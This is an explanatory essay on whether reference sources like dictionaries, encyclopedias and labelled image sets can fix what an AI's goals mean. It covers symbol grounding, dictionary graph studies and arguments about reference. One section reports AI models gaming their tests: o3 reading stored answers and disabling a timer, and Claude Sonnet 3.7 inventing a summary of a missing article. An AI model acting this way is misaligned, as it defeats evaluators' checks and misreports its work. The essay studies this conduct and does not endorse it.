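# Whether dictionaries, image databases and other reference sources can fix what an AI's goals mean

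## Can an AI look up what its goal means?

People now give AI systems goals in ordinary words. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that was told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", walked to a table, picked up the can and carried it to the shelf. An instruction like that works only if "watering can" and "green bin" refer to the same things for the machine as for the speaker. One proposal is that the machine can look the words up. A *lookup resource* is a store of information about words or things that a system can consult or learn from in training, such as a dictionary, an encyclopedia or a collection of labelled photographs. If these resources record what people mean by "strawberry", then a capable AI told to fetch one should be able to find out what to fetch.

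The proposal is plausible because people look up what words mean all the time. Someone who doesn't know the word "medlar" can read that it is a small brown fruit, eaten when it has gone soft, look at a photograph, and then pick one out at a market. Children do something similar before they can read. *Let's look at leeks!* summarises earlier experiments in which two-year-olds who learned a word from a picture went on to apply it to the object itself.

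But a learner has to know how to use a picture, or any other lookup resource, before it can help. Nine-month-olds hit, rub and grasp at photographs as if the object were there, and *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* treats this as a sign that they do not yet know that pictures stand for things. In *Learning from picture books*, Khu, Graham and Ganea (2014) taught infants a new word for a new object from one picture book, used the word in a second book that showed a hidden property of the object, and then gave them the real object. The 21-month-olds tried to bring out the property significantly more often than the 18-month-olds, and learning the name first did not help the younger group.

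Machines have used lookup resources with some success. *K-LITE* (2022) describes a vision model that learned rare names with the help of explanations in common words. The system looked up each name in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, or in the online dictionary Wiktionary, and trained on the name and its entry together. In *Large-Scale Zero-Shot Image Classification from Rich and Diverse Textual Descriptions*, Bujwid and Sullivan (2021) paired the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with Wikipedia articles, and tested whether a model could recognise categories for which it had no training pictures. Using the articles gave much better results than earlier systems had achieved with category names alone, although standard methods still generalised poorly from one family of categories to another.

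Robots can now run the search themselves. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, gives the example of a robot that has to sort objects into the correct compost, recycling and trash bins for the user's location. Live Science's *Robots receive major intelligence boost thanks to Google DeepMind's thinking AI* reports that, in the demonstration, the robot recognised that the user was in San Francisco and found recycling rules on the internet. Parada gives no success rate for the task. The example is also somewhat favourable to the proposal, because a city's published rules determine which bin is correct, so a robot that finds the rules has found the answer. An encyclopedia article about strawberries doesn't determine what a strawberry is, and it can be wrong.

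The reader of the medlar entry also already knows what fruit is, has eaten some, and wants to bring home the right thing. How far the argument applies to a machine depends on whether the machine has some equivalent of this knowledge, experience and desire.

### The strawberry problem

In *Goal-concept identification* (April 2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a small problem that is a good test of the proposal. Someone wants to tell a machine with general intelligence, in effect, "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either", and needs to get across which things count. A system's *goal concept* is the concept it uses to decide which possible outcomes achieve its goal. Here, it should include edible strawberries and exclude plastic and poisonous ones.

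Yudkowsky leaves out several problems on purpose. The machine might mug somebody for a strawberry or cause damage on the way to the shop, but other measures would have to ensure that it chooses safe plans. Nobody has to spell out the whole of human values either, though a distant side effect might affect any of them. He also sets aside philosophical doubt about what people ought to mean by "strawberry". People have a pretty good idea of what they intend, and some things are definitely strawberries, which is enough as long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them.

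Fetching a strawberry is about as favourable a case for lookup as there can be, because strawberries are common, people largely agree about them, and reference sources describe and picture them at length. If lookup does not settle the goal concept here, it is unlikely to do so for "a fair outcome" or "a healthy patient". Success would settle only which object to bring, so a machine with a perfect strawberry concept might still mug someone to get one.

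### Words, concepts and things

"Meaning" can refer to several things, and how promising the lookup proposal looks depends on which one is at issue. The *word* "strawberry" is a string of ten letters, or the sound that goes with it; French speakers use a different word for the same fruit. A *concept* is whatever a person or a machine uses to tell strawberries from everything else. Two people can share the word but have different concepts. A botanist's may depend on how the plant forms its fruit and a cook's on taste and smell, though the two will usually agree about which fruits are strawberries.

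The *referent* of a word is the thing or kind of thing it picks out. "Strawberry" picks out one particular fruit in "the strawberry on the counter" and a kind of fruit in "the strawberry originated in gardens". The *extension* of "strawberry" is the set of all things the word applies to, including unfamiliar white varieties and fruit that nobody will ever pick. Someone who asks whether a plastic strawberry "is" a strawberry is asking whether the extension includes it.

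*Speaker's meaning* is what a person intends to convey by words on a particular occasion, as opposed to what the words mean in general. Someone who says "give me a strawberry" at a picnic wants one that is ripe, clean and ready to eat. A stage manager who says the same thing ten minutes before the curtain goes up may well want the plastic one. The philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of meaning on speakers' intentions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* says his work has had a lasting influence on philosophy, linguistics and psychology. Programmers met the same distinction early on. A columnist in Quanta Magazine recalls an old Symbolics computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which guessed the intended command after an error and was right surprisingly often. A dictionary can help with what words mean in general, but it has no information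 about the occasion on which someone uses them.

*Grounding* is whatever connects a word, or an internal state of a machine, to the things in the world that it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* distinguishes two kinds of theory that philosophers have often confused. A semantic theory states what the expressions of a language mean, while a foundational theory explains how they come to have those meanings. In the article's analogy, an anthropologist may ask which table manners a group has, or how any action comes to count as good or bad manners. Lookup resources answer the semantic question for readers whose other words are already grounded. The proposal to fix an AI's goals by lookup also needs an answer to the foundational question, because a machine that has only more words is not obviously any closer to the things those words are about.

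### How different systems come to have a goal

What looking a word up could change depends on how the system came by its goal in the first place.

A *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its developers collect examples, give each a *label*, such as "strawberry" or "not a strawberry", and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. The classifier has no goal, but it defines one when somebody connects it to a machine that acts, such as a robot arm that keeps searching until the classifier outputs "strawberry". Any mistake the classifier makes is then a mistake about the goal. The labels may also be wrong, and Yudkowsky points out in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* that a good enough fake also fools the person doing the labelling.

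When an agent has a written objective, programmers write down a score and the agent learns or searches for actions that raise it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mentions the system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people intended it to be played. It had nothing to look up, because its objective was a number and contained no words. Writing the word "strawberry" into such a program would change little, because the word would only name some quantity, and the surrounding code would determine which things counted.

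Developers train a *large language model* to predict text, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. Learning to predict text does not by itself give the model a task to carry out. The further training rewards responses that people or other models judge to be good and, on many tasks, responses that score well on an automatic check. The trained model then gets its particular goal from the words of each request. Because its goals come in words and it can read a dictionary entry or call a search engine before it acts, the lookup proposal fits this kind of system best.

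A *vision-language model* learns from both images and text, so it can connect the word "strawberry" with how strawberries look and with sentences about them. It also takes its goals from requests. To move a robot, developers can add a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into motor commands. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, as Parada describes it, a vision-language model plans the task, can search the web, and passes instructions in plain language to a second model that moves the arms. What the planner finds out about recycling affects the arms' movements only if those instructions reflect it.

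The leading models now rarely need to look a word up. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the images at more than one billion. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for a model released in June 2026, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets and synthetic data. Material on that scale must include many descriptions and photographs of strawberries, and a model trained on it hardly needs a dictionary when someone asks for one. Whether reference sources can fix what an AI's goals mean therefore now also depends on what models have learned from those sources and whether that learning governs what they do. People can read and correct a dictionary entry or a city's recycling rules, but they cannot read what a model has learned in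 the same way.

### Recognising, interpreting and pursuing

The claim that an AI "knows what a strawberry is" can mean three things. The AI may *recognise* strawberries, telling them from other things. It may *interpret* the request, working out what this speaker wants done, with which strawberry, and why. And it may *pursue* what the speaker requested, acting to bring it about. A machine can do some of these without the others. The proposal treats them as one because the person who looks up "medlar" does all three without noticing the difference.

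*SAM 3* (2025) presents a model that takes a short phrase or an example image and marks the matching objects in a picture or video. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) gives "segment all ripe apples" as a typical prompt. Given "strawberry", the model is meant to outline the strawberries, though it does less well with terms from outside the domains it was trained on. The outlines don't show how many strawberries the person wants or whether they want to eat them, so another system has to supply that information.

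Robots that run on vision-language-action models fail in a different way, close to the strawberry case. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a simulated scene fixed and changed only the object named in the instruction, which was always visible and within reach. Across four models, the robot moved towards the object it had habitually picked up in that scene in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and towards the newly named object in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could accurately identify the named object. The habit probably comes from training data that pair each scene with only a few tasks. When Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the habitual object from the scene in *When Vision Overrides Language*, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced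 the instruction with gibberish and saw nearly the same movement.

Instructions do affect what these robots do, however. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined two of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", or deleting the instruction had a strong effect on the predicted movements, while naming an object that was absent from the scene had comparatively little. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that naming another visible object can redirect a robot to it, although the robot often grasps something even when the instruction gives it no valid target. An outside classifier can recover an object's name from the robot's internal record of the word, but this does not show that the robot's model has interpreted the word or worked out what anyone wants.

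METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a clearer case of an AI interpreting a goal without pursuing it. It asked o3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2025, to write fast code for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer where the scoring program had already stored it, and switched off a function that the scorer needed to measure the running time. METR then asked o3 whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" in ten attempts out of ten. This shows that o3 could interpret the request when asked, but not that it was using that interpretation while it wrote the code. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user had intended, so in those cases it may have misinterpreted the request.

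The behaviour is not limited to o3 or to speed tests. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of tasks in which one file, which should have asked for a summary of an article, was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Researchers dispute what such cases imply about more capable systems. Clearer instructions have helped in some tests, but have not solved the problem. When METR told o3 to solve a task in the intended way, or not to cheat, it still planned to cheat in most runs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who tested more models on more varied tasks, found that telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment cut the rate substantially, but not to zero. It is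 hard to see what a lookup resource could have added in the summary case, since it is common knowledge that a summary needs something to summarise.

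## What a dictionary can teach and what it presupposes

Someone who looks up "medlar" learns something from the entry because she already knows the words "small", "brown" and "fruit". In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad considered a learner without that advantage, a person who knows no Chinese and has to learn it from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition she looks up consists of more characters she doesn't understand, so she never learns what any of them means.

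The argument has four premises. The shape of a word is arbitrary, so nothing about the letters in "zebra" shows what the word refers to. A dictionary connects words only to other words. A definition teaches a meaning only to someone who knows what the words in it mean. And a dictionary contains a finite number of words, so a person who keeps looking up the unknown ones must eventually come back to one she has already looked up. So at least some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions. Harnad called the question of how they get it the *symbol grounding problem*. His conclusion leaves open that a learner could pick up nearly all her words from a dictionary once she had the first few.

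The third premise looks the most doubtful, because people have deciphered ancient scripts and secret codes without a key. Harnad agrees that learning Chinese as a second language this way would be difficult for an adult but perhaps not impossible. Codebreakers rely on a first language, experience of the world, word frequencies, and guesses about what a government or an ancient people would have written about. If the learner found seven words that the dictionary defined by their order in a repeating series, she might guess that they were the days of the week. Someone with no first language and no experience of the world would have nothing to compare the pattern with. Harnad thinks that her task is impossible, and that a program which only manipulates symbols is in the same position. He adds that giving her all of Chinese literature would not help. Researchers disagree about whether the same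 is true of large language models.

### The dictionary as a graph

Harnad and his colleagues later gave the argument a mathematical form. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008) treats a dictionary as a *directed graph*, a set of points joined by arrows. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from one word to another if the first appears in the definition of the second. Every word has a definition, including the words used in definitions.

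Suppose a reader starts with a set of known words, *U*, and can learn a new word as soon as she knows every word in its definition. One round of looking things up takes her from *U* to

R(*U*) = *U* ∪ {*v* : every word in the definition of *v* belongs to *U*}.

She repeats this until a round adds nothing new. If she has reached every word in the dictionary by then, *U* is a *grounding set*.

A grounding set must contain at least one word from every circle of definitions, meaning every chain in which each word helps to define the next and the last helps to define the first. A learner who starts with none of the words on a circle cannot learn them from definitions alone, because the definition of the first one she learned would contain the previous word on the circle, which she would already have to know.

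Breaking every circle is also enough. Suppose *U* contains a word from each circle, but the reader gets stuck with some words unlearned. Each unlearned word must have another unlearned word in its definition, which has another in its own, and so on. Since the dictionary is finite, this trail eventually returns to a word it has already passed, forming a circle of unlearned words. This contradicts the assumption that *U* contains a word from every circle, so the reader can learn every word.

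A reader who starts with no words never learns one, because every definition contains at least one word. This is the same conclusion Harnad reached, but the proof gives no new reason to accept his third premise, because the learning rule already assumes it. The proof is useful because it lets researchers count how many words a reader needs to start with.

Three more terms help with the counting. The *kernel* of a dictionary is what remains after repeatedly deleting every word that no remaining definition uses. Each dictionary has only one kernel, and it is always a grounding set. The *core* is normally a large group of words inside the kernel. A chain of definitions leads from any word in the group to any other, and their definitions use no words from outside it. The core is usually not enough to define the rest of the dictionary. The kernel words outside the core are the *satellites*.

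A *minimal grounding set* is a grounding set with the fewest possible words. A dictionary usually has a great many of these sets, all inside its kernel. Finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every graph, though real dictionaries have turned out to be easier than the worst case.

### A dictionary of fourteen words

Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2009), in *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space*, illustrate these ideas with a small artificial dictionary.

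| Word | Definition | Word | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | red fruit | good | not bad |
| bad | not good | light | not dark |
| banana | yellow fruit | no | not |
| color | light dark | not | no |
| dark | not light | red | dark color |
| edible | good | tomato | red fruit |
| fruit | edible | yellow | light color |

No definition uses "apple", "banana" or "tomato", so these are removed first. No remaining definition then uses "fruit", "red" or "yellow", and once those are removed, none uses "color" or "edible". The six words left are the kernel: "bad", "good", "dark", "light", "no" and "not". The core is "no" and "not", because each is defined using only the other.

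The dictionary has three circles, one for each pair of opposites or synonyms: "bad" and "good", "dark" and "light", "no" and "not". A minimal grounding set takes one word from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such sets. A reader who knows "good", "light" and "not" can work out the other eleven words in four rounds. She gets "bad", "dark", "edible" and "no" in the first, "color" and "fruit" in the second, "red" and "yellow" in the third, and "apple", "banana" and "tomato" in the fourth.

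But she still can't tell an apple from a tomato, because the dictionary defines both as "red fruit". If someone sent her to fetch an apple, she might well come back with a strawberry. The learning rule counts a word as learned when the reader understands its definition, even if the definition doesn't pick out the right things. Real dictionaries define apples in more detail, but the counts for real dictionaries use the same rule.

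### Four English dictionaries

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) analysed four dictionaries. Those from Cambridge and Longman are for people with a limited English vocabulary, and their definitions are supposed to use only about 2,000 common words. The researchers found that some definitions broke this rule and that some words had no definition. The two larger works were Merriam-Webster's dictionary and WordNet, whose definitions the makers of ImageNet also used.

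| Dictionary | Meanings analysed | Kernel | Core | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 1,094 |

The kernels make up between 7% and 12% of the meanings analysed, and the smallest grounding sets make up a little over 1%. For the two large dictionaries, several days of computing produced sets that are close to the minimum size but may not be the smallest possible. In principle, someone who knew the right 373 words could learn the other 24,759 in the Cambridge dictionary from their definitions.

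The 1% figure is uncertain because it seems to depend a good deal on how researchers prepare the text. A year earlier, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013) put the smallest sets for the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries at 1,973 and 2,254 words, about five times as many as the later study found. It also counted 70,545 words in Longman, where the later study counted 31,026 meanings. Even these larger sets are only 3% or 4% of their dictionaries.

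People learn the core words youngest and use them most often, followed by the satellites and then the rest of the dictionary. This fits the idea that children first learn a grounding set from experience and then build on it. But the evidence is weak, because the differences are modest, common words are likely to appear in many definitions anyway, and many of the rarer words lacked ratings of age and concreteness.

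Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that the satellites were the most concrete words in the dictionary, and that the core was no more concrete than the words outside the kernel. The 2013 study had found that the core was the most concrete part, but it had ratings for far fewer words. In all four dictionaries, at least half of the smallest grounding set came from the core, so a learner would probably have to ground some fairly abstract words directly, as well as words for things a child can see and touch. An abstract word such as "misfortune" is harder to ground by pointing, but Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues note that one can still give examples of misfortune and of good fortune.

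All these counts depend on large simplifications, such as using only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech. Blondin Massé and colleagues give the example of "dominant", which Longman defines as "the fifth note of a musical scale of eight notes". Longman gives 16 meanings for "scale" and four for "dominant", and neither word has its most frequent meaning here. A graph built from first meanings would link the wrong "scale" to the wrong "dominant".

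The researchers also ignored word order and left out grammatical words such as "if", "the" and "not". This makes "glee at another's misfortune", the meaning of "Schadenfreude", the same definition as "misfortune at another's glee". A real reader would need to know the grammar and the small words as well as her 373. But the learning rule is stricter than real life, because people often understand a definition that contains a word they don't know. A more realistic count could therefore be higher or lower.

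Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, tried to avoid some of these simplifications. They used software to turn the definitions in eight dictionaries into *abstract meaning representations*, which are graphs of concepts joined by labelled relations. The notation numbers the different senses of a word, so "admonish" meaning to warn is a different concept from "admonish" meaning to scold. The kernels grew, with WordNet's going from about 5% (7,131 of 146,498 words) to more than 20% (11,277 of 52,153 concepts).

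However, only 52,153 of WordNet's 206,185 definitions survived the conversion, mostly because the researchers kept only the first when several definitions ended up with the same label. They also set the labelled relations aside for the count and plan to restore them later. They have not yet computed minimal grounding sets for the new graphs, so there is no new figure to compare with the 1%.

### Would 1% of the words be enough?

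A definition can be very useful to a learner who has the grounding to understand it. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues imagine a starving person surrounded by edible mushrooms and similar-looking poisonous toadstools. If someone who knows tells her that the striped grey ones are poisonous, she doesn't have to find out by eating them. A learner can acquire some words only from a definition. The paper's example is "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it.

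The source of a definition doesn't need to be grounded. Harnad points out in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that a dictionary, a textbook or even a language model can teach a new word, as long as the learner knows what the words in the explanation refer to. This supports the lookup proposal, because a robot with enough grounding could learn from an ordinary dictionary.

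The researchers don't believe that 1% would be enough in practice. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call it "almost certainly false" that people learn one minimal set from experience and everything else from definitions. They think people more likely combine the two throughout their lives. Picard and colleagues (2013) suggest that learners may need some redundancy in what they ground, and Harnad writes in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that people need, and do, much more grounding than the formal minimum.

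One reason is that definitions are approximate. In Harnad's 1990 example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then recognise one at first sight. But a horse painted with stripes also fits the definition. The dictionary could add that the stripes must be natural, but there would always be another case to exclude. Harnad calls definitions "approximate kluges" and says that, except perhaps in logic and mathematics, they would have to be infinite to rule out every counterexample.

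This hardly matters for most readers, because painted horses are rare and people tend to notice the paint. It matters more for a machine that searches for anything that satisfies a definition, because it may settle on a plastic strawberry. Small errors may also build up along a chain of definitions. If a reader's idea of "fruit" is a little too broad, her idea of everything the dictionary defines as a fruit is too broad as well. Some words in Merriam-Webster are 14 steps from the kernel, and a reader who starts from a minimal grounding set has at least as far to go.

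Words for sensations raise a separate difficulty. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues accept that a person has to see ochre, or smell something acetic, to know what those words refer to. But a computer program selected the words in a minimal grounding set because they break circles of definitions, so the set need not include words for the colours, smells and tastes that a learner has to experience. Someone who knew only the 373 words might understand every word in the entry for "strawberry" and still not know what a strawberry tastes like.

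Experience also lets people correct a concept that started out wrong. Harnad borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people use the word "gold" for a shiny yellow metal, then discover fool's gold, which looks the same, and have to find better ways to tell the two apart. Harnad argues that even if every early sample had been fool's gold, "gold" could still have been the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. They could not have discovered the difference by reading their own dictionary, because it would have contained the same mistake.

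### Does grounding need senses and action?

The graph results show that some words need a source of meaning outside the dictionary, but they don't show what that source has to be. Blondin Massé and colleagues mention two sources for humans, experience and what people are born with. Harnad's 1990 proposal has three parts. A learner first forms *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the many shapes that a horse casts on the retina. She can use these copies to judge how alike two things look, but not to identify a horse, because there are too many copies and they blend into the ones that mules and donkeys produce.

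She therefore also needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that separate horses from whatever she might confuse them with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these from examples, with feedback on whether it named them correctly. The names of such categories can then combine into descriptions like "horse with stripes", and a new word defined this way inherits the grounding of the old ones. On this account a picture is not enough by itself, because Harnad says that an iconic representation no more means its object than the image in a camera does.

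A well-known thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle casts doubt on the idea that senses can solve the problem. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions perfectly by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts Searle's view that adding cameras and microphones to the room would supply "just more Chinese", because the man would receive their signals as more symbols to look up in his rulebook.

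Harnad agrees that plugging a camera into a finished symbol system would not work. His design has no separate symbol system, because the detectors that pick out horses also determine what "horse" refers to. He admits that even a machine that passed all his tests might lack subjective meaning. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Searle was concerned with understanding, which he left unexplained, while Harnad asked how symbols connect to things and was hopeful of an answer. A robot that fetches strawberries needs that connection, whether or not it understands anything. Harnad says that a program that only serves as an automated dictionary needs no meanings of its own, because its users supply them. The robot's users can't supply meanings for it when it has to choose between two objects on a table.

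In 1990 Harnad expected motor skills to matter but left them out of his model, in which the network only had to receive images and learn to name them. He now says that a machine must also be able to do things in the world with what its words refer to. He argues that knowing a category means doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, and that learners find out what this is by getting it wrong. Someone who eats a toadstool gets a correction that she could not have got from a photograph. Similarly, a robot that squeezes a plastic strawberry gets information that it might miss by looking.

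Action plausibly helps to ground words, but it is less clear that every grounded word requires it. People learn to recognise the moon and talk about it, though almost nobody has touched it. Harnad could reply that pointing at the moon and naming it are also actions, and that other people correct a child who gets it wrong. But if naming counts as acting, a program that names photographs and learns from its mistakes would seem to qualify, and his later requirement would add little to the one he set in 1990. The dictionary studies can't settle whether grounding requires action, because they compared words and did not test learners.

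## Whether words learned from text alone refer to things

A dictionary defines "strawberry" in a line or two, but a reader of recipes, novels, crop reports and complaints to supermarkets could also learn that strawberries bruise easily, stain shirts and cost more in winter. Harnad thought that a learner with no first language would gain nothing even from the whole of Chinese literature, since it would only give her more symbols. Developers have since tried something close to this with large language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which specialists in language processing split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language.

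A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a *vector*, a long list of numbers. During training, a program uses the vectors to predict the next word in a text, then adjusts the numbers to make the real next word more probable. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "strawberry" should have a vector closer to that of "raspberry" than to that of "gearbox".

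Patterns in text carry information about the world because people wrote the text while dealing with it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give the example of "veni, vidi, vici", whose verbs follow the order of events. Text even conveys a good deal about how things look. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) cite research showing that what people born blind learn from language about animals' appearance matches sighted people's knowledge on most points, but not on colour.

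Text is a biased sample. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post on the debate, points out that writers tend to mention what is unusual, such as a black sheep, and leave out what everyone knows. Lexicographers describe the typical case, so a learner would benefit from both ordinary text and dictionaries.

With enough text, a learner can find out far more about strawberries than any dictionary entry contains. Whether the learner's word "strawberry" refers to strawberries is a separate question.

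### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much form it gets. *Form* is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. *Meaning* is a relation between forms and something outside language, which they write as

M ⊆ E × I.

Meaning can be defined as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding *e* means recovering *i*. Listeners do this with the help of a second relation, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same across all its uses. A model trained on text receives only the expressions.

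"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in response to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she is talking about. If someone laid a coconut and a rope in front of it, it could not tell which was which.

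The argument rests on three claims, all of which critics have disputed: that meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, that text gives a learner only the form of language, and that a learner who sees only one side of a relation cannot work out the other.

Bender and Koller gave the bear's attack as a prompt to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do much better. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen, with some coaxing, got reasonable-sounding advice about bears from GPT-3. Bender replied that the story is meant to show what the octopus's input lacks, and that it matters little in which situations the octopus could fool A. How well a model converses therefore neither proves nor refutes the argument. For anyone who wants a machine to fetch things, a better test is whether it can pick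 out the coconut.

Bender and Koller describe two narrower tests. In the first, a model trains on a huge amount of program code without seeing any program run, and then has to work out what a program does. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, which list inputs with the outputs they should produce. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get some meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. In the second, a model trains on English text and a separate, large collection of photographs, and then has to say how many of the dogs in a picture are jumping. They say this is impossible because the training data never links the words to the pictures.

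Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. They accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or with records of successful conversations, to the extent that these reflect what speakers intended. Today's leading models also train on images and human feedback, so the argument does not apply to them as it stands. It may still apply to many of the words they use, because the training data for those words is presumably mostly or entirely text.

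### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the claim that meaning has to be a relation to things. "Justice" and "wit" mean something, but nobody can point to what they refer to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" though none exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house, and people know the word without having considered all the possibilities. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

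*Conceptual role theory* holds that the meaning of a concept lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. For example, the equation *f* = *ma* doesn't define force, mass or acceleration by itself, but someone who knows how the three are related can think about them without knowing what they ultimately are. On this view, whether a language model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to each other. A model can learn the right relations from text because human concepts produced the text, much as an astronomer can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

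So the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means. It lacks the part about what coconuts look like, just as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the modern concept of water.

This is more convincing for stamps than for strawberries. A piece of paper is a stamp because of what people do with it, but putting a plastic strawberry in a fruit bowl doesn't make it a fruit. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, and treat it as one optional part of a concept's role. They also say that someone who has the right relations can determine the referent. But each relation leads to another concept, so a learner trying to find a strawberry on a table has the same difficulty as the dictionary reader, and must at some point recognise something without being told what it is related to.

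Other philosophers think conceptual roles explain much less. Coelho Mollo and Millière think conceptual roles can account for the meaning of only a small group of words, such as "and", whose meaning consists in the inferences they allow. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even "and" has no meaning when a language model produces it.

### Inherited reference and Twin Earth

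Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that text is more than form. They ask the reader to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who sends a text message with the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it.

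Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that one false sentence. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and his only substantive belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. But Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because otherwise his message would have been true. It seems to follow that people can refer to things without much knowledge or experience of them.

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this idea, known as *externalism*, in the 1970s. It holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In Kripke's simplified picture, someone names a thing, others learn the name from that person, and a chain of speakers connects each later use to the thing. Luke's word is at the end of a chain that starts with Peano.

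Putnam made the point with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like Earth. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, abbreviated XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have believed the same things about what they called "water" and drawn the same conclusions from those beliefs. But the word on Earth referred to H₂O and the word on Twin Earth to XYZ, because each community had been talking about the liquid on its own planet.

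Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. It refers to them because she uses it for whatever tree experts use it for.

If this is how reference works, a language model may be in Luke's position. It learned "Peano" from sentences written by people whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and it doesn't need direct contact with him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of experience with things doesn't rule out its words referring to them. In their view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, and they do not claim to have shown that it does.

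One obstacle is that passing on a name may require an intention. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) cites Kripke's condition that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as the previous speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be elaborate, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. They consider it an open question whether a language model has even a simple, implicit intention of this kind.

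Their last example is Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy's words refer to things, although he has only ever had text. But readers may credit him with intentions because he is a human being who wants to leave. The example shows that isolation need not prevent reference, though a language model may still lack something else that lets Izzy's words refer.

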